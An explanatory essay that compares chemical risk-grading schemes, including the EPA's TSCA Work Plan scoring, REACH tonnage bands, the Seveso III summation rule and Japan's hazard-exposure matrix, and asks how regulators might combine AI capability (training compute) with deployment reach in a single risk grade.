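# Combining AI capability and deployment scale in one regulatory risk grade

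## Hazard, exposure and the purpose of a risk grade

A risk grade is a single level, such as high, moderate or low, that a regulator assigns to an item by a set method and that determines which legal duties apply to it. Chemical regulators often base their grades on how harmful a substance is and how much of it people or the environment are exposed to. Similarly, lawmakers can now roughly measure what an AI model can do and how many people use it. It is still unsettled whether AI regulation should combine these two measurements in one grade or have each trigger duties separately.

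Toxicologists call the first input hazard and the second exposure. Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, whatever the amount in use; the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* ties it to a chemical's intrinsic properties. A potent nerve poison in a sealed flask at the back of a laboratory would have a high hazard but almost no exposure. A mild irritant in every bottle of shampoo in the country would have a low hazard, but millions of people would be exposed to it every day.

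Risk depends on both hazard and exposure. Marx-Stoelting, Ritz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards*, give the standard definition of risk as the probability of an adverse effect under specified circumstances of exposure, and describe the four steps by which assessors estimate it. Assessors identify the kinds of harm a substance can do, work out how the harm varies with the dose, and estimate how much of the substance reaches people, how often and for how long. They then combine these findings into a statement of how probable harm is, with its uncertainties.

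Few chemicals get a full risk assessment. In *A Decision Analytic Approach to Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization*, Mitchell, Pabon and colleagues (2013) note that the hazard and exposure data needed do not exist for the vast majority of chemicals in commerce. The OECD's review of national schemes, *International Best Practices for Identification of Priorities within Chemicals Management Systems*, found that missing data was the most common difficulty. A regulator still has to decide this year which firms must test, which must report and where to send inspectors. A risk grade lets the regulator make these decisions before full assessments exist.

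US law defines a high-priority chemical as one that may present an unreasonable risk "because of a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure" (quoted in EPA, 2018). The words "may" and "potential" allow the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set priorities on suspicion and look for proof afterwards.

Some critics think that even this gives exposure too much weight. EU rules on pesticides and on biocides, such as disinfectants, ban or severely restrict some substances on hazard alone. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues, in a position paper from a 2025 expert symposium in Berlin, object that if regulators classified ethanol as a carcinogen, it would disappear from disinfectants while people went on drinking it. An example that supports acting on hazard is bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient that manufacturers used in baby bottles. *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026),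 a paper by the campaign group ChemSec, dates the first evidence of its toxicity to the 1930s. The European Food Safety Authority set a tolerable daily intake in 2006 and cut it tenfold in 2015, then by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023, when its experts concluded that current exposure put consumers of all ages at risk. ChemSec argues that the chemical's widespread use and concerns about its toxicity should have been enough for a ban decades ago.

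That is a good argument against waiting, but a weaker one against using exposure. "Widespread use" is a crude measure of exposure, and a risk grade relies on crude measures taken early. The estimate that changed by a factor of 200,000 was a hazard estimate, the dose that experts thought people could tolerate.

### The five working parts

Any such scheme has a hazard measure, an exposure measure, a rule for combining them, cut-offs that divide the result into grades, and duties for each grade. EPA's *TSCA Work Plan Chemicals* (2012), a methods document under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, has all five in a few pages.

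EPA ranked each chemical's hazard as 1, 2 or 3 on every toxic effect for which it had ready data, such as cancer, nerve damage, harm to reproduction and harm to aquatic life. The highest rank became the hazard score, so a chemical that damages nerves at low doses scores 3 even if it is otherwise harmless. For most effects, EPA stopped looking once it had found one 3.

EPA added three sub-scores and converted the total to an exposure score of 1, 2 or 3. The sub-scores covered the type of use, yearly releases, and whether anyone had found the chemical in people, wildlife, drinking water or the wider environment. A widely used consumer product scored 3 for use, and releases above 100,000 pounds a year also scored 3. For chemicals without release reports, EPA instead used production volume, the number of sites and the kinds of use, which it acknowledged only indicate potential releases and are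 not exposure data.

Such a quantity is a proxy. A regulator measures it because it is readily available and hopes that it varies with what matters. Production volume is a reasonable proxy for exposure when a fairly constant share of each tonne is released into the environment, but a poor one for a chemical that factories make in bulk and consume on site.

EPA added three scores for each chemical: its hazard, its exposure, and its tendency to break down slowly or build up in living things. The total ran from 3 to 9, and 7 or more meant High. The lower cut-offs were less clear, since the document's diagram puts a total of 4 in Low and its text puts it in Moderate. The duty fell mostly on EPA itself, which undertook to consider High chemicals for further review. EPA put chemicals it lacked the data to score in a separate group for information gathering, so that missing data would not be treated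 as a sign of safety.

Under the scheme, EPA began with 1,235 chemicals, removed duplicates and unsuitable entries to reach 345, listed 83 as High, and picked seven for risk assessment in 2012. It insisted that listing a chemical was not a finding of risk. Quartz, for example, harms people only as very fine dust in the lungs, mostly in jobs such as sandblasting and stone cutting, and workplace rules already cover those jobs. Explosive chemicals are a real case like the sealed flask. EPA dropped them at the outset because it judged that their dangers force such strict handling that people rarely come into contact with them.

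Suppose that the nerve poison in the flask and the irritant in the shampoo both break down quickly and so score 1 for persistence. The poison scores 3 for hazard and 1 for exposure, and the irritant scores 1 for hazard and 3 for exposure, so both total 5 and are graded Moderate under this rule. A regulator would want a good lock for the poison and perhaps a change of recipe for the shampoo, but can't tell from the total which response is needed, because it doesn't show whether the hazard or the exposure is high.

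### What the numbers allow

EPA's 1, 2 and 3 carry less information than ordinary numbers. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, drew the distinction between ordinal and ratio scales that most people still use. An ordinal scale gives only order. The usual example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest. Equal gaps or equal ratios between its numbers have no physical meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. Weight is a ratio scale, and so is any count, whether of eggs or of people.

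Stevens classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. On an ordinal scale, we can change the numbers in any way that keeps their order, so 1, 2, 5 ranks three levels of hazard as well as 1, 2, 3. On a ratio scale, we can only multiply all the numbers by the same positive constant, as when converting pounds to kilograms.

Multiplying hazard and exposure scores requires ratio scales. Without them, whether a substance with high hazard and low exposure ranks above one that is moderate on both can depend on how the levels are numbered.

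| Substance | Hazard labels 1, 2, 3 | Hazard labels 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High hazard, low exposure | 3 × 1 = 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Moderate hazard, moderate exposure | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The ranking flips even though neither substance has changed. This cannot happen with ratio scales. If new units turn every hazard figure *h* into *ah* and every exposure figure *e* into *be*, every product *he* is multiplied by the same *ab*, so the order stays the same. The product may still be a bad estimate of harm, but the ranking does not depend on the units. Adding the scores is not safe either, because addition requires equal steps between the numbers, and nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 in EPA's hazard score equals the step from 2 to 3.

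Engineers have the same problem when they decide which faults to fix first. Many of them rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings. Wheeler's *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) applies criteria from a car-industry manual and finds two faults that both score 360, one that makes the vehicle unsafe without warning and one that spoils its fit and finish. Each affects about one vehicle in three, and the cosmetic fault scores as high only because it is harder to detect at the design stage. Wheeler, a statistician, calls the whole practice nonsense. Stevens was more tolerant of arithmetic on ordinal data, allowing it "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, but he warned that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Stevens's tolerance seems about right for sorting systems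 into three coarse grades, except near a cut-off, where a change of labels can decide which duties a firm faces.

Much of EPA's raw data was on ratio scales, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight and pounds per year. Grouping the data into bands discarded the ratios, so a chemical made at one million pounds a year gets the same score for production volume, 3, as one made at a billion.

### Capability and reach

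An AI risk grade would sort general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The EU AI Act defines these as models that are trained on a large amount of data, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

Capability is the candidate for the hazard input. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the range of tasks that a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. Capability matches hazard only loosely, because a hazardous property such as toxicity is only a capacity for harm, while the ability to find software flaws helps people fix them as well as exploit them.

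Reach is the candidate measure of exposure. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, defines it as the number of people who directly interact with a model. (The term is unrelated to REACH, the EU chemicals law that sets duties by yearly tonnage.) The definition excludes people who only read an article that a model wrote or see a feed that a model arranged, because otherwise every internet user would fall within the reach of every major model and the figure would be useless to a regulator.

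Röttger and colleagues contrast two kinds of harm from AI. A very capable model might help someone build a biological weapon, though there is no agreement on how likely that is or how bad it would be. A modestly capable model with a political slant has little effect on any one user, but it may shift a society's beliefs if millions of people use it. They judge the second kind of harm to be less severe but almost certainly already happening. According to the preamble of the AI Act, systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole market or society, increases with both a model's capability and its reach.

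Capability is hard to measure directly, so regulators use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its predictions, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the proxy is appealing because a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises, and because compute is countable and comes from a concentrated chip industry. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk unless its provider can rebut the presumption.

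*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that developers can estimate compute before they build a model and that outsiders who run or monitor data centres may be able to check it. It also warns that the same compute yields more capability each year as algorithms improve, that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and that compute predicts risk poorly because it takes no account of how models spread through the economy. In toxicological terms, compute stands in for hazard, and exposure is missing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sensibly concludes from the improvement in algorithms that compute should set a model's minimum tier but never its maximum.

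Reach is a count of people and training compute is a count of operations, so both are measured on ratio scales. But a model with twice the training compute is not twice as capable in any sense a regulator could use, so compute can at best rank models roughly by capability. Multiplying compute by the number of users would therefore give a stable number with no clear meaning.

The reason for grading chemicals applies to AI more readily than the arithmetic does. For chemical and biological dangers, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies the main evidence gap as the step from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) attempts that step for misuse, using explicit risk models in which expected harm depends on both an AI model's capability and the conditions of its release. Until such estimates are dependable, AI regulators are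 in roughly the position EPA was in during 2012, with a long list to assess and little time.

The analogy between a count of an AI model's users and a chemical's tonnage might fail in several places. Toxicologists define exposure by amount, frequency and duration, whereas reach measures only the number of users, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe a few times a month may count as much as someone who confides in it every night. A chemical's hazard also stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a model's may not. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to capability that emerges from how people use a model after its training, in which case capability and reach are not independent. Finally, the person harmed by a chemical is usually the person exposed to it, whereas the user of an AI model may be the victim or may be harming people who have never used the model and would not be included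 in a count of users.

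## How REACH and Seveso use volume to set duties

European law relies on volume from the start, whereas EPA used production volume only for chemicals without release reports. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, a firm's main duties depend on how many tonnes of a substance it makes or imports in a year. *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, deals with major accidents and sets duties by the tonnes on a single site.

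Under REACH's basic rule, headed "No data, no market", a firm must usually register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency before making it in the EU or selling it there. To register, the firm submits a dossier on the substance's properties and uses. It must produce the data itself, and how much data is required depends on its tonnage of the substance.

### Four tonnage bands

Under REACH, a firm must register a substance once it makes or imports at least one tonne a year, and must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The range between two of these thresholds is called a tonnage band. Each firm counts only the tonnes it makes or imports itself. If the substance was already on the European market before REACH and the firm has made or imported it for at least three consecutive years, the firm uses its average yearly tonnage over the three preceding calendar years, which reduces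 the effect of one unusually busy year.

Each band keeps the requirements of the bands below it and adds its own.

| Tonnes a year, per firm | Examples of what the band adds |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Melting point, flash-point and solubility in water; skin and eye irritation in laboratory cultures; gene mutation in bacteria; acute toxicity by mouth; short-term toxicity to water fleas; biodegradability |
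| 10 or more | A 28-day repeated-dose study in one species; a screening study for harm to reproduction, preferably in rats; short-term toxicity to fish; a chemical safety report |
| 100 or more | A 90-day study in rodents; a study of harm to the unborn young of rats or rabbits; long-term toxicity to water fleas and fish; build-up in fish |
| 1,000 or more | The study of unborn young again, in a second species; a study that follows exposed animals and their offspring |

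Many of these tests have exceptions, and some depend on earlier results. At 100 tonnes, for example, a firm needs the study of animals and their offspring only if its shorter studies showed some sign of harm to reproduction, but at 1,000 tonnes it needs the study regardless.

REACH allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. At 100 tonnes and above, a firm must therefore send the Agency a testing proposal and a timetable before it starts new studies. Firms that register the same substance share data, but none has to pay for data that its own tonnage band does not require. The four tonnage limits date from the original law and were still in the consolidated text of September 2025.

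The chemical safety report, due from 10 tonnes, combines hazard and exposure. The firm first assesses the substance's health hazards, physical hazards such as explosion, and environmental hazards, and whether it persists and builds up in living things. For health, the firm must work out a "derived no-effect level", which the copy of REACH's first annex on reachonline.eu defines as the level above which people should not be exposed. If the substance falls into none of the listed hazard classes and does not persist and build up, the assessment ends there. Otherwise the firm must estimate exposure for each use it has identified and describe the resulting risk. It must then apply measures that control the risk and, where suitable, recommend them to its customers.

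EPA added exposure to a hazard score it already had, whereas a REACH tonnage band sets how much a firm must find out about a substance's hazards. This makes sense when testing is expensive, because a firm already knows how many tonnes it ships, but nobody knows whether a new chemical harms unborn children until someone pays for the study. The drawback is that low-volume chemicals remain the least studied. A substance that poisons slowly could be sold at 9 tonnes a year for decades without a 28-day study.

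An AI rule that followed this pattern would require more capability tests as a model gained users. Delaying tests until use grows is harder to justify for AI than for chemicals, since a popular model can gain millions of users within weeks of release, long before a regulator could ask for a second round of tests.

### Where hazard enters

REACH exempts a list of substances from registration at any tonnage because enough is known about them to expect minimal risk. If volume were the only input, sugar would face heavier duties than most carcinogens. The list includes sucrose, glucose, vitamin C, distilled water and helium.

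Hazard can also raise a firm's duties. In the band from 1 to 10 tonnes, a firm must supply all the data in the first row of the table for a substance that is new to the market. For an older substance, it must do so only if the substance meets one of two criteria. The first is that the substance is likely to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or to persist and build up in the environment. The second is that it is likely to have any recognised health or environmental hazard and also has dispersive uses, particularly in consumer products. Firms can predict these hazards with computer models that estimate toxicity from chemical structure. If neither criterion applies, the firm supplies only physical and chemical data, such as the melting point, and any other data it already has.

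The cancer criterion is an override, meaning it sets a high grade on one input alone. The consumer-product criterion requires both some hazard and some exposure. The lowest band therefore contains its own small grading scheme, which measures exposure by type of use because every substance in the band has a similar tonnage.

The EU also used both hazard and volume to set the timetable for older substances. Firms could not test everything at once, so it set deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018.

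| Older substance | 1 to 100 tonnes | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 |
| Very toxic to aquatic life, with possible long-term effects | 2018 | 2010 | 2010 |
| All others | 2018 | 2013 | 2010 |

The law lists these dates as conditions, but together they form a matrix of hazard and volume, which Japan and Australia use explicitly. The dates also imply an exchange rate between hazard and volume. The EU treated one tonne of a carcinogen as being as urgent as 100 tonnes of a severe aquatic poison or 1,000 tonnes of a substance with neither label.

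Hazard plays its largest role in authorisation. The EU can identify a "substance of very high concern" by its properties alone, such as strong evidence that it causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, a tendency to persist and build up in living things, or effects of equivalent concern such as hormone disruption. Once the EU puts such a substance on its authorisation list, no firm may sell or use it after a set date without permission for that use. This requirement has no tonnage band, so a workshop that uses 50 kilograms a year needs permission just as a factory that uses 500 tonnes does. Exceptions include controlled research on less than a tonne a year and mixtures that contain very little of the substance.

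Volume still affects which substances reach the authorisation list. The Agency normally gives priority to substances that persist and build up in living things, have wide dispersive uses, or are made in high volumes. The number of entries also has to fit the Agency's capacity to handle applications. A carcinogen with a small, specialised market may therefore wait a long time to be listed, even if its hazard qualifies it.

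### Hazard or risk

Authorisation is also central to a long dispute over whether hazard alone should justify legal restrictions. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues use ethanol as an example on one side, and ChemSec uses bisphenol A on the other. Both sides have better arguments than these examples, and REACH's rules for granting authorisation help to clarify them.

Supporters of hazard-based rules can argue that a reassuring exposure estimate means little for some substances. Experts cannot determine a safe dose for some carcinogens, so no level of exposure to them counts as controlled. Persistent substances build up in the environment, so current exposure can be far below future exposure. Suppose that factories release 10 tonnes a year and that a fraction *d* of the stock *S* in the environment breaks down each year. The stock stops growing when breakdown equals release, so *dS* = 10 and *S*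 = 10/*d*. If half breaks down each year, the stock settles at 20 tonnes. If only 1% does, it climbs towards 1,000 tonnes but reaches only about 95 after ten years. A regulator who measured exposure in the tenth year would find less than a tenth of the eventual level, and a ban at that point would leave most of the 95 tonnes in place for decades.

Under REACH, if a firm shows adequate control of the risk, the European Commission must grant it permission for most substances that require permission. For carcinogens without a safe dose, and for substances that persist and build up, the firm must instead show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

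Supporters of risk-based rules can reply that a hazard class is a poor guide to danger. The European cancer categories reflect the strength of the evidence that a substance causes cancer, not the dose required, so a weak carcinogen and a potent one can have the same label. A rule triggered by that label then requires the same effort from firms using either substance, though the benefits differ greatly. It may also do harm if a firm replaces a well-studied chemical with one that nobody has examined closely. The tonnage bands make this more likely, because a substitute with a small market has had to undergo few tests. REACH partly guards against such swaps by requiring the Commission to consider whether switching to an alternative would reduce overall risk.

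Regulating by hazard seems right for irreversible harms and for substances without a safe dose, and regulating by risk seems right for most other cases. REACH comes close to this, using hazard to decide which substances need permission and, outside the worst classes, risk to decide whether to grant it. In practice, the hazard trigger mainly shifts the burden of proof, so the firm has to show that a use is under control and the authorities don't have to show that it is dangerous. Like some chemical harms, the publication of an AI model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) is hard to reverse, because a regulator cannot recall the copies.

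### Contact and tonnage

REACH also mostly stops using tonnage to set duties for intermediates, which are substances a factory makes only to turn into other substances. If an intermediate never leaves the reaction equipment except for sampling, REACH does not apply to it. If the factory removes and stores it, the firm must register it from one tonne, but it can use the information it already has and need not run new tests. The same rule applies if the firm ships it to another plant, up to 1,000 tonnes a year. Above that, the firm must add the data in the first row of the bands table. REACH also exempts stored and shipped intermediates from authorisation.

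These lighter duties apply only under "strictly controlled conditions". Equipment must rigorously contain the substance throughout the substance's life cycle. For shipped intermediates, this includes containment during cleaning, maintenance, sampling and waste disposal. Only trained staff may handle shipped intermediates, and they must purge the system before opening it. A firm that does not meet the conditions must submit the data normally required for its tonnage.

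Under REACH, a firm that sells 5,000 tonnes a year of an ordinary industrial solvent has to meet the requirements of all four tonnage bands. If it makes 5,000 tonnes of a contained intermediate and ships it to another plant, it has to meet only the first band's requirements. If it uses the intermediate where it makes it, it doesn't have to run any new tests. The tonnage is the same in each case, but the duties differ because people are much less likely to come into contact with the intermediate.

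This arrangement is weak because the firm itself confirms that the conditions hold, or states that its customer has done so, and both companies save money by confirming them. An AI model that a developer uses only internally would resemble a contained intermediate. A regulator who gave it lighter duties would need to be able to check the containment without relying on the developer's word.

For other substances, REACH adjusts tonnage-based duties case by case. A firm can omit many of the animal studies required from 10 tonnes upwards if information on exposure and safety measures justifies it. The Agency can ask for extra studies when, for instance, consumers' exposure comes close to toxic levels. Even at 1,000 tonnes, a cancer study is not automatically required. The firm may propose one, or the Agency may require one, if the substance has widespread, dispersive uses or there is evidence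 of frequent or long-term human exposure, and if earlier evidence also suggests that it can cause mutations or early signs of cancer.

These corrections are needed because tonnage omits most of what toxicologists mean by exposure. On REACH's form for registrations of 1 to 10 tonnes, the firm has to give information that nobody could work out from the tonnage. It has to state whether factories, professionals or consumers use the substance, and whether industrial and professional users keep it in a closed system or disperse it. It also has to give the likely routes into the body (mouth, skin or lungs), the parts of the environment that the substance reaches, and whether contact is accidental, occasional or continuous.

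Counting each firm separately creates another gap. If ten firms each make 9 tonnes of the same substance, 90 tonnes may reach the market without any of them having to write a chemical safety report, while a single firm that makes 10 tonnes must write one. Splitting production among ten suppliers doesn't make the substance any safer to breathe in.

Substances in finished goods can also fall outside the tonnage count. An importer has to register a substance in goods only if it totals more than a tonne a year and the goods are meant to release it, as a scented eraser releases perfume. A softener that slowly leaks out of imported vinyl flooring does not have to be registered, because the flooring is not meant to release it. The importer normally has to notify the Agency if the softener is a substance of very high concern, makes up more than 0.1% of the flooring by weight and exceeds a tonne a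 year, unless the importer can rule out exposure in normal use and disposal. Firms do not have to register polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, but they generally have to register the building blocks.

Tonnage is much easier to establish and check than better measures of exposure. A firm knows the figure without research, and an inspector can compare it with invoices and customs records. An exposure estimate depends on assumptions about ventilation, gloves and customers' habits, and under REACH the firm chooses those assumptions and benefits from a low estimate. Tonnage is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must investigate first, even though firms can anticipate a threshold and stay below it. It is a poor final measure of exposure, and REACH rarely uses it as one.

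### Seveso III and the summation rule

Seveso III is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant accident released dioxin in 1976. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) describes the aim of the preceding version as preventing major accidents that involve large quantities of dangerous substances and limiting their consequences. Seveso III counts the amount present on a site rather than yearly tonnage, because the amount present limits how much an accident can release. A plant that receives a tonne of toxic gas every morning and uses it by evening gets through 365 tonnes a year, but a leak could release at most one tonne.

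Each hazard category has its own pair of limits, called qualifying quantities. A site that reaches the lower limit must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. A site that reaches the upper limit must also write a safety report and prepare emergency plans. The limits are 5 and 20 tonnes for the most acutely toxic substances and 50 and 200 tonnes for the next toxicity group, according to the table reprinted by the Polish labour-protection institute CIOP. Some substances, such as ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient that can explode, have their own limits. If a substance belongs to several hazard categories, the lowest limit applies.

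Most large sites hold more than one dangerous substance, and an operator could otherwise stay just below the limit for each. The summation rule deals with this. The operator divides the quantity *q* of each substance by its qualifying quantity *Q* and adds up the results. The site is in the tier if

*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + … ≥ 1.

A site might hold 3 tonnes of a substance in the most toxic category and 30 tonnes of one in the next group. Each amount is well below its own lower limit.

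| Substance | Quantity held | Share of lower limit | Share of upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic category | 3 tonnes | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| Next toxicity group | 30 tonnes | 30/50 = 0.60 | 30/200 = 0.15 |
| Sum | | 1.20 | 0.30 |

The first sum exceeds 1 and the second does not, so the site has only lower-tier duties. If the operator expanded to 12 tonnes and 100 tonnes, the upper-tier sum would be 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, and the site would move to the upper tier even though neither substance had reached its upper limit. Exceeding a limit briefly may be enough to trigger duties, since the directive has no exception for short peaks, according to draft answers to questions about it (European Commission, 2016).

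Dividing by *Q* is the same as multiplying by a hazard weight of 1/*Q*. In the example, one tonne of the more toxic substance counts as much as ten tonnes of the other. Unlike EPA's scores, the rule preserves ratios, because it uses the tonnages themselves until the final comparison with 1. Measuring everything in kilograms would not change the sums. An AI regulator could apply the same method to a developer whose users are spread over several models, each below a limit on its own, if someone could assign a defensible *Q* to each level of capability.

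Setting the weights would be the hard part, because they are judgements. The European Union sets separate limits for several grades of ammonium nitrate. One grade has a lower-tier limit of 5,000 tonnes and an upper-tier limit of 10,000, while a more strictly regulated grade has limits of 350 and 2,500. A tonne of the more strictly regulated grade therefore counts as about 14 tonnes of the other at the lower tier but only 4 at the upper tier, even though the substances are the same at both tiers.

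The rule also has operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards. A site could therefore keep toxic gas beside flammable liquid, with a sum of 0.9 for each, and have no duties under the directive, even though a fire in the liquid might release the gas.

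## How Japan and Australia grade chemicals by hazard and exposure together

Japanese officials add up the tonnage of a substance from every firm in the country before they grade it, which closes the gap REACH leaves by counting each firm separately. They then estimate how much of the total escapes into the environment and combine that estimate with the substance's toxicity in a published matrix. Australia's regulator also publishes a matrix, but each firm grades its own chemicals and has to prove more about them as exposure rises.

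### From tonnes to emissions in Japan

Japan amended its Chemical Substances Control Law (CSCL) in 2009 to take exposure into account. Firms that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical in a year report that amount and how much they shipped for each use. Officials screen the substances whose national total exceeds 10 tonnes. Horie (2016) explains in *Risk Assessment Scheme Under CSCL* that officials look only for long-term harm that reaches people or wildlife through the environment. They exclude accidents and exposure at work, indoors or from direct use of a consumer product.

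To get from tonnes to exposure, officials use emission factors. An emission factor is the share of each tonne that escapes to air or water during production or a particular use. The estimate for a substance is

emissions = Σ (tonnes made × production factor) + Σ (tonnes shipped for a use × factor for that use),

where both sums run over all firms. For human health, officials count emissions to air and water, and for wildlife only those to water.

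Suppose several firms together make 5,000 tonnes of a substance, and 0.1% of it escapes to water during production. Plastics factories use 4,000 tonnes and release 0.5% of that. The other 1,000 tonnes goes into household cleaners, and 40% of that goes down the drain. (These release rates are invented.) Total emissions are 5 + 20 + 400 = 425 tonnes. The cleaners use a fifth of the tonnage but cause 94% of the emissions. A REACH tonnage band would not reflect this difference.

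Officials lower the estimate for substances that break down readily. For household cleaners and three similar uses, they first deduct the roughly 62% that sewage works remove (67% of the substance in the 92.1% of waste water that is treated). They then halve all emissions to water. In the example, the two steps reduce 425 tonnes to 89. The halving is a stopgap because, as Japan's health, economy and environment ministries acknowledge in *On the Screening Assessment Method* (2022), they lack good evidence on how much faster such substances disappear from rivers and lakes. They chose 0.5 because a substance must degrade by at least 60% in a standard test to count as readily degradable, and they did not want to assume more than that. If a substance would escape priority status only because of the halving, experts review it individually.

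### Hazard classes and missing tests

Assessors measure hazard to wildlife by the predicted no-effect concentration (PNEC), the level in water below which they expect no harm. They take the lowest toxic concentration found in tests on algae, water fleas and fish, and divide it by a safety factor. The factor is 10 if there are long-term tests on all three groups, and larger if some are missing. Hazard class 1 covers PNECs up to 0.001 milligrams per litre, and the upper limit rises tenfold with each class, to 1 milligram per litre in class 4. Substances with a higher PNEC fall outside the classes.

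For human health, officials give a substance a class for each of four effects (general toxicity, harm to reproduction, mutations and cancer) and use the most severe. For the first two, they divide the highest dose that did no harm in animals by safety factors. If a 28-day rat study found no harm at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, they divide by 10 for the difference between rats and people, 10 for differences among people, and 6 for the short study. The result, 0.05, puts the substance in class 3. A year-long study with the same finding would remove the factor of 6 and put the substance in class 4, so weaker evidence leads to a more severe class.

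A complete lack of evidence can raise the hazard class further. A substance gets class 1 by default if nobody has tested it on aquatic life, and class 2 if tests for general toxicity or mutations are missing. The ministries set these defaults at the worst class that the tests they can demand could produce. But they ask firms for data before applying a default, and Horie reports that many substances without hazard information stayed off the priority list.

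The Environment Ministry's minutes of an expert meeting in November 2025 describe a firm that had offered to test a mixture containing the substance under review. Officials postponed the default while they waited for the results, but then rejected the results because the mixture contained too little of the substance and nothing showed that the two were equally toxic. The substance got class 1 for wildlife and a High grade. Several experts wondered whether the firm had tested what it actually makes, in which case the officials should have assessed the mixture in the first place.

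### A matrix that works as a sum

Officials look up a substance's priority in the following matrix. They use the same matrix for health and for wildlife, but grade the two separately.

| Estimated national emissions a year | Hazard class 1 | Hazard class 2 | Hazard class 3 | Hazard class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure class 1: above 10,000 tonnes | High | High | High | High |
| Exposure class 2: 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes | High | High | High | Medium |
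| Exposure class 3: 100 to 1,000 tonnes | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Exposure class 4: 10 to 100 tonnes | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Exposure class 5: 1 to 10 tonnes | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

The sum of the two class numbers determines the grade in all twenty cells. A total of 5 or less is High, 6 or 7 is Medium, and 8 or more is Low. The ministries themselves state the rule for High. To set that cut-off, they ran fuller risk assessments on substances with good data, then chose the combinations that caught every substance of concern and as few others as possible.

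Unlike EPA's scores, the classes on Japan's wildlife scale have equal steps, since each one stands for a factor of ten. If *E* is emissions in tonnes and *P* is the PNEC in milligrams per litre, then, apart from rounding to whole classes,

exposure class + hazard class ≈ 10 − log₁₀(*E*/*P*).

Adding the classes is therefore a rough way of dividing emissions by the PNEC, and the cut-off for High lies around *E*/*P* = 100,000. A full assessment is similar, but assessors divide the concentration in the water by the PNEC and start to worry when the ratio reaches 1. *E*/*P* would rank substances in the same order as that ratio if a tonne of emissions raised the concentration equally for every substance. In practice, the increase varies because one substance may leak from a single factory into a small river while another spreads thinly across the country.

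Rounding into classes can rank substances in the wrong order, as it can in any risk matrix. A substance with emissions of 1,100 tonnes and a PNEC of 0.09 is in exposure class 2 and hazard class 3, so it is rated High. One with emissions of 900 tonnes and a PNEC of 0.011 is in class 3 on both, so it is rated Medium, although its *E*/*P* is nearly seven times as large.

The equivalence is looser for human health, because class 1 has no numerical limit. It is reserved for substances known to cause cancer or inheritable mutations in people, which may have no safe dose. A known human carcinogen is rated High once emissions exceed 10 tonnes, while a probable one, in class 2, is rated High only above 100 tonnes. Moving from class 2 to class 1 therefore has the same effect as multiplying emissions by ten. A known carcinogen with emissions of 5 tonnes is still only Medium, so class 1 does not override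 exposure. Japan's law does have an override elsewhere, for toxic substances that persist and build up in living things, which it controls on their properties alone.

EPA's 2012 Work Plan added up scores that had no common unit, and the results can look odd. In EPA's *TSCA Work Plan* (2016), bis(chloromethyl) ether, a potent human carcinogen, scored 3 for hazard, 1 for exposure and 1 for persistence. Potassium citrate, a common food additive, scored 2, 3 and 1. Both were rated Moderate, but the food additive had the higher total, 6 to 5. Persistence could also add as many points as hazard, whereas in Japan quick breakdown lowers the emissions estimate by less than the width of one exposure class. EPA's ratings did change with new data. EHS Daily Advisor's *2014 TSCA Work Plan Assessment Update* (2014) reports that ten chemicals moved from Moderate to High after firms reported larger volumes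 and more uses in consumer and children's products.

### What the Japanese screening finds

In 2015, officials screened 7,678 substances and gave 21 of them priority status. In the latest screening, ten years later, they gave it to six out of 7,595, according to the Environment Ministry's *Domestic Measures on Chemicals* (2026).

Most substances drop out on exposure alone. The economy ministry's *Fiscal 2025 Screening Results and Next Steps* (2025) gives the number in each class.

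| Exposure class | Human health | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 203 | 103 |
| 4 | 559 | 344 |
| 5 | 1,176 | 849 |
| Below class 5 | 5,592 | 6,260 |

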